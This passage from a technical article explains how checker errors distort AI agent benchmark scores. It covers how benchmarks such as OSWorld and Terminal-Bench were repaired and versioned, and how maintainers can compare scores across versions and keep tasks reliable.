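4. In total, about 688 tasks pass, so the observed score is 68.8%.

In general, let b be the share of broken tasks, c the agent's true success rate on sound tasks, f the share of correct attempts that the checker rejects, and g the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. Then:

observed score = (1 − b) × [c × (1 − f) + (1 − c) × g]

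With the same error rates, a perfect agent would score 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90), and an agent that completes nothing would score 1.9%. Because these scores are only 83.6 points apart, a true difference of ten points appears as about 8.4.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true success rate:

c = [observed score ÷ (1 − b) − g] ÷ (1 − f − g)

This correction depends on accurate error rates, which can differ between agents. Suppose another agent also completes 80% of the sound tasks, but its writing style leads the checker to wrongly reject only 5% of its correct answers. It scores 72.6%, nearly four points more than the first agent, although the two are equally good. The expert labels from Lù and colleagues showed much larger differences between agents on WebArena. The formula also assumes that agents fail every broken task, but an agent that does nothing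 can pass some of them.

The most tempting mistake is to use the wrong number for f. The 10.7% of false negatives that Dong and colleagues found is a share of recorded *failures*, while f is a share of *correct attempts*. If w is the share of recorded failures that were really successes, S is the observed score, and the checker never accepts incorrect work, then:

f = w × (1 − S) ÷ [S + w × (1 − S)]

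If w is 10.7%, f is 30% for an agent that scores 20%, but only 2.6% for one that scores 80%. Dong and colleagues' audit combined several agents and benchmarks, so its 10.7% can't be converted into a single value of f. To measure f directly, auditors need to sample both recorded successes and recorded failures and judge whether the agent completed the task in each attempt.

### What carries over to real work

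A trustworthy score on one benchmark may be a poor predictor of performance on other work. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified but finished only 28.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Pro. On the 79 tasks that used less common versions of Linux or unusual desktops, it finished 10.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 78.5% of the same 79 tasks, slightly above its overall score. The drop for MiniMax M3 suggests that it learned the standard test environment much better than general computer use.

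Live websites present difficulties that hosted copies lack, such as CAPTCHAs and changing pages, but newer models can do well on them. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80.0% of 100 tasks on live websites, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. The tasks include filling in forms and combining information from several sites. Browser Use wrote both the benchmark and the scaffold, so the result shows what its own product can do under favourable conditions. With only 100 tasks, the margin of error for the 80% score is about 8 percentage points. The run cost $580.87, or about $7.26 per completed task.

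*cua-speedrun* lists ClawBench, WildClawBench and MyPCBench among other benchmarks that test an agent as someone's personal assistant. A personal assistant's work depends on one user's habits, accounts and history. Most hosted suites leave these out or replace them with an invented profile, so a good score in a hosted shop or office program doesn't by itself show that an agent can do this kind of work.

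Specialist office work seems harder still. On Snorkel AI's benchmarks for particular business fields, the best agents pass 18.4% of the tasks in revenue operations, 25.1% in finance, 30.5% in insurance underwriting and 46.0% in legal work. Gemini 4 Argon leads in revenue operations and legal work, Grok 4.6 in finance and Grok 4.7 in underwriting. These tests are also simulations, but they suggest that an agent's rank on a general benchmark is not a good enough reason to choose it for a particular department.

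A buyer can estimate what a score would mean for staff time. Suppose a task takes a person 96 minutes, about the median for OSWorld 2.0, and checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes. If unfinished work has to be redone from the beginning and s is the agent's rate of binary completion, the average human time per task is:

20 + (1 − s) × 96 minutes

With Sai's binary completion rate of 28%, this comes to 89 minutes, a saving of only seven. Someone who mistook its partial score of 73% for a completion rate would expect 46 minutes and a saving of 50. The actual time could fall between these estimates if staff can continue from where the agent stopped, but they first have to find out which parts are right. Neither benchmark score includes the time needed to check the agent's work or finish what is incomplete, but a supervised trial can measure both.

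## Repairing a released benchmark and comparing versions

Users keep finding faults in a benchmark after its release, and new faults appear as websites and software change. Fixing them makes later scores more accurate but harder to compare with earlier ones. OSWorld is the best-documented case among web and desktop benchmarks.

### The OSWorld-Verified repair

OSWorld underwent more than 400 hours of checks before its release in April 2024, but outside organisations, including Moonshot AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Simular, still reported about 300 issues. About ten people at XLANG Lab then spent roughly two months verifying and fixing them, and released the repaired benchmark in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified. If they worked full time, they spent around 3,200 hours in total, about eight times as long as the original checks took and about as long as another team needed to build TheAgentCompany.

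The issues fell into several classes:

| Class of fault | Example | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed websites | Apple's product comparison page got new address parameters. | Check the address instead of the page's structure, and allow approximate matches. |
| Blocked access | Ticket and shopping sites turned away automated visitors. | Use a proxy, or move the task to a similar site. |
| Expired dates | A booking period had no places left. | Extend the period from four months to eight or more. |
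| Ambiguous wording | "Purple" could mean light or dark purple. | Accept a range of colours, or state the requirement. |
| Rejected alternatives | An agent double-spaced two paragraphs but not the empty line between them. | Accept both versions. |
| Unreliable setup | The setup software typed before the document had opened. | Wait until the document is open. |

Many of the reports came from agent developers, who have more reason to look for undeserved failures than for undeserved passes, so the repairs may have corrected more false negatives than false positives.

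XLANG Lab's policy was to change the checker first and the instruction only when necessary, to keep scores as continuous as possible. Changing only the checker also lets maintainers who have stored an agent's final files rescore them without running the agent again, whereas a new instruction always requires a new attempt.

Changing only the checker can still alter what a score means. The team replaced pass-or-fail scoring of some documents with a score between 0 and 1. For e-books, it averaged the scores of the parts instead of multiplying them, so an agent that got two of three parts right would score 0.67 instead of 0. Some incomplete work that earned nothing before therefore earns partial credit in the new version.

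XLANG Lab also set up a central evaluation service on Amazon's cloud. It runs up to 50 environments at once and cuts a full evaluation from over ten hours to minutes. To get a verified score, developers upload their agent's code for XLANG Lab to run, but developers can keep the model itself private. Trusted institutions can submit their own monitoring data and trajectories instead.

When everyone runs their own copy of a benchmark, a developer who finds a faulty task gains little by reporting it and may fix only the local copy. Over time, scores reported under the same benchmark name come from different tests. The service prevents this by running the benchmark centrally, but developers then depend on one group's time and judgement. Because of the exception for trusted institutions, not every verified score comes from the same machines.

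*GTA1* (2025) reports that its agent scored 45.2% on the original benchmark with the model o3, and XLANG Lab measured 53.1% for GTA1 with o3 on the new one. The 7.9-point difference includes the effects of repaired tasks, new machines and any differences in how the two teams ran the agent, so nobody can say exactly how much the repair raised scores.

### The dispute over updating in place

OSWorld-Verified replaced the old tasks in the same public repository, and the team kept editing the new ones. Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions had changed again since the July release. It calls this "highly atypical" for a benchmark that isn't designed to change, because corrected tasks can make models appear to improve when they haven't.

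Suppose a repair changes 36 of a benchmark's 361 tasks, and an agent's success rate on those tasks rises from 30% to 70% because they are now clearer. Its overall score rises by about four percentage points, although the agent is the same.

The two organisations also describe the July update differently. Epoch AI says that the update changed most instructions and checkers, whereas XLANG Lab says that it changed instructions only when absolutely necessary. Both can be right if most of the edits to instructions were minor. XLANG Lab rightly published a log of its fixes so that readers can judge the changes themselves, and later edits also need a log and a new version number. The name alone doesn't reliably identify the version because, according to Epoch AI, people often still call the repaired benchmark "OSWorld".

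In XLANG Lab's defence, leaving known faults in place is also misleading, and a frozen task that depends on a live website will change anyway. The team also re-ran many agents in July 2025 and asked people to compare new results only with the results of those runs. The weaker part of its approach is that the benchmark kept the same name when tasks changed afterwards.

XLANG Lab adopted frozen releases for its next benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0*. Each release records the version details described earlier and a hash of each task, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The team corrects faults in a new release and leaves the old one unchanged. Scores are comparable only within one release.

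With frozen releases, scores on an old release can't be compared with scores on a new one. Running six of the original models once on OSWorld 2.0 costs about $10,400 at the prices Steel.dev lists. A team that issued a release for every small fix would either spend a lot on new runs or have very few comparable scores.

It therefore makes sense to look for faults continuously but release repairs in batches, perhaps twice a year. A fault that affects many tasks may justify an earlier release. Between releases, maintainers can publish a list of known faults without changing the tasks.

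Some benchmarks change their tasks for reasons other than repair. *OS-Omni* (2026) plans numbered waves of 300 tasks, each harder than the last, so that agents don't reach the maximum score or learn leaked answers in training. The tasks within each wave are fixed, but scores from different waves aren't directly comparable. Because the second wave is harder, a score of 40% on it could represent better work than 50% on the first.

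### What the Terminal-Bench repairs changed

Buchanan and colleagues provide the best measurements of what a repair does to scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, they audited the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which people and language models had already reviewed before release. Within months, users had opened more than 50 reports of defects. The audit led to repairs in 28 tasks, which became version 2.1. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect:

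- In 16 tasks (57%), the instruction and checker disagreed. One checker required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this.
- In 12 tasks (43%), outside packages, services or web pages had changed.
- In eight tasks (29%), the environment or its limits could stop a correct solution from running. The repaired version requires the reference solution and checker to run reliably within the limits, with the 1.5-fold margin described earlier.

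The team then ran 19 agents on both versions. The ranking stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order), but some agents moved by up to three places and individual scores changed by up to 12 points.

The pass rates for the 28 repaired tasks imply that accuracy rose by an average of only about 4.2 points across all 89 tasks. The paper's summary reports a rise of over 10 points, but that figure is not an average. Five tasks account for most of the average gain. In one of them, agents write a program that works in both C and Python. Repairing only that task's tests raised its pass rate from 5% to 80%, so agents had probably been solving it before the repair.

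Ten of the 28 pass rates fell after the repair. Some of the small falls may be due to chance, but one task dropped from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old checker no longer had its reference data and was accepting wrong outputs. Readers should be suspicious of a repair that only raises scores, because checkers usually accept some wrong outputs as well as rejecting some correct ones.

The gains were also uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained over seven points more than expected from the general trend, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and fixing a task's checker doesn't help an agent that can't do the task.

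Another developer, Z.ai, had already repaired the same benchmark. Where an instruction and its checker conflicted, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to match the checker. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the checker to accept any correct solution, because spelling out the checker's requirements in the instruction can give away part of the answer. Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it couldn't read images, which is true of some models but handicaps those that can.

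These are command-line tasks, so the size of the gains may not apply to web and office work, but the kinds of defect do. Websites change much as software packages do, and a tight step limit can block a correct solution just as a tight memory limit can. The main difference is that rerunning the reference solution can miss some changes to a website. This check was enough in the Terminal-Bench audit because every outside change the audit found also broke the reference solution, but a website redesign can affect only agents.

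*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrected a benchmark of 690 office tasks, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. One task asked the agent to delay a meeting, which would have made it end at 18:30. The instructions said no meeting could end after 18:00, but the checker failed any agent that refused. Ten email tasks failed agents that copied the text faithfully, because of how the instruction displayed line breaks.

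Styles and Miller then ran GPT-4 on both versions, and its score rose from 49% to 57%. They attribute the whole gain to a fairer benchmark, but some of it may come from extra help given to the model, because they also wrote clearer tool descriptions and raised the limit on one search tool from five results to 200.

GPT-4's published score in 2024 was 43%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 97.7% in 2026, a difference of almost 55 points. When Styles and Miller reran GPT-4, it scored about six points higher on the old tasks and another eight points higher with the corrections. With both models on the corrected version, the gap is 41 points. Even this may overstate progress, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training.

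### Comparing 60% on one version with 66% on another

Suppose agent A scored 60% on version 1 of a 200-task benchmark. The maintainers then repaired 20 of the tasks, and agent B scored 66% on version 2. Part of the six-point difference may come from the repairs.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a guide for users of a public collection of AI tests, suggests running either the older agent on the new version of the benchmark or the newer agent on the old version. The table shows what each option would reveal in this invented case, assuming that repeat attempts give the same result.

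| | Passes on 180 unchanged tasks | Passes on 20 tasks before repair | Version 1 | Passes on 20 tasks after repair | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 118 | 2 | **60%** | 10 | 64% |
| Agent B | 120 | 6 | 63% | 12 | **66%** |

Running A on version 2 gives 64%. The difference of six points then splits into two parts:

66 − 60 = (64 − 60) + (66 − 64) = 4 + 2

The repairs added four points to A's score, and B scored two points higher than A on version 2, the repaired benchmark. If A had scored 68% on it, B would have been the worse agent despite its higher published score.

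If B is run on version 1 instead, three of the six points come from the repairs and three from the difference between the agents. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the repairs helped A more than B. The comparison on version 2 is usually more useful because version 1 still contains the faulty tasks. But if the provider has withdrawn A's model, the agents can only be compared directly on version 1.

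The 180 unchanged tasks serve as a control. If A passes 118 of them in the first run but only 110 in the second, the repairs can't be the reason. The cause could be chance, a different model version or slower machines. Maintainers can save money by running A only on the 20 repaired tasks and a random sample of the others. If the published results list each task separately, readers can compare A and B on the unchanged tasks without running anything.

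A conversion formula can't replace the new run. On Terminal-Bench, the average relation between the versions was:

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

This would turn A's 60% into 64.5%, close to the result in the example. But for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the formula was off by more than seven points, a larger gap than the one between many neighbouring agents.

Developers have re-run older models on OSWorld 2.0 after its tasks and grading changed. The table uses partial scores published by Anthropic and OpenAI and collected by Steel.dev and the AI software company Vellum.

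| Newer and older model | Newer model's score | Older model's earlier score | Older model's score in the new setup | Apparent lead | Lead in the same setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 | 77.9% | 70.6% | 75.4% | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 | 77.9% | 66.1% | 72.9% | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 62.6% | 65.7% | 10.0 | 6.9 |

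About two-thirds of the apparent lead in the first comparison disappears. Repaired tasks are not the only difference between the old and new setups, and OpenAI's new setup includes only the tasks that work offline. The last column is still the fairer way to compare the two models in each row, but not to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's.

### A maintenance routine

Maintainers should run every reference solver whenever someone proposes a change, and also on a schedule, perhaps weekly for tasks that use live websites and monthly for the rest. Buchanan and colleagues automated the runs for proposed changes, so that a command on the proposal builds the environment and runs the reference solution. Where agents work from the screen, a person should occasionally check that the buttons are still visible.

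A solver run can miss faults in the checker itself, such as one Chen (2026) describes in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. τ-bench's reward function works out the right answer by resetting the database and running the reference solution on it, but doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own software, which doesn't read the database again, but Chen's software scored each attempt later and so graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting this lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% over 4,320 attempts and changed which agent came first.

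Chen could correct the scores without running the agents again by replaying their recorded function calls on a clean database. This is a good reason to keep complete logs. Chen also proposes simple tests that maintainers can run after every change to a checker:

- The reference solution passes, and an agent that does nothing fails.
- An accepted alternative spelling passes.
- Scoring the same attempt twice gives the same verdict and leaves the database unchanged.

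An agent that does nothing must fail every task, except those where doing nothing is the right outcome and the checker doesn't also require a correct explanation.

Language models can help sort reports and draft repairs, but people should approve the repairs. In the Terminal-Bench audit, the automated workflow flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair (57.1% precision), and missed eight others that needed it (71.4% recall). These figures were calculated against the final repairs, which the workflow had helped to choose, so an independent test would probably be less favourable. Buchanan and colleagues let the workflow propose changes but not make them.

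Each repair needs an entry in a public change log. For the task about the top five customers, an entry might read: "In release 1.2, the checker now accepts names separated by commas. The instruction is unchanged. Three of 40 stored attempts change from fail to pass." The number of changed results is the most useful part for readers of old scores, but few logs include it.

Dong and colleagues recommend giving tasks, environments and checkers a joint version, because a change in any of them can alter a score. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* uses versions such as 3-A, where the number goes up when a change could affect results and the letter changes when people have to run the test differently. The first column below uses this scheme, and the last has suggestions for handling existing results.

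| Change to version 3-A | New version | Existing results |
|---|---|---|
| Someone renames a setting in the benchmark's software. | 3-B | Keep them. |
| The checker accepts another valid answer. | 4-A | Score the stored attempts again. |
| An instruction changes. | 4-A | Run agents again on that task. |
| The website or virtual machine changes. | 4-A | Run at least a sample of all tasks again. |
| The maintainers retire a task. | 4-A | Recalculate old scores without it. |

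Even a single version of a benchmark can have more than one official number of tasks. Xie and colleagues allow developers to leave out eight OSWorld tasks that depend on Google Drive. An agent that passes 240 of the remaining 361 scores 66.5%, but its score on all 369 could be from 65.0% to 67.2%. Every published score should therefore include the number of tasks as well as the version.

Maintainers should also decide in advance when to retire a task. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a security benchmark, recommends rebuilding or removing tasks whose intended target remains uncertain. For web and office tasks, a workable rule is to suspend a task when its reference solver fails in two scheduled runs, and retire it at the next release if any of these conditions holds:

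- The website or service it needs no longer exists, and no equivalent is available.
- Two reviewers still disagree about the correct result after a rewrite.
- A repair would change the ability that the task tests.

In the third case, the maintainers can add the repaired task under a new name. Otherwise, results for that task from different releases would come from two different tests.
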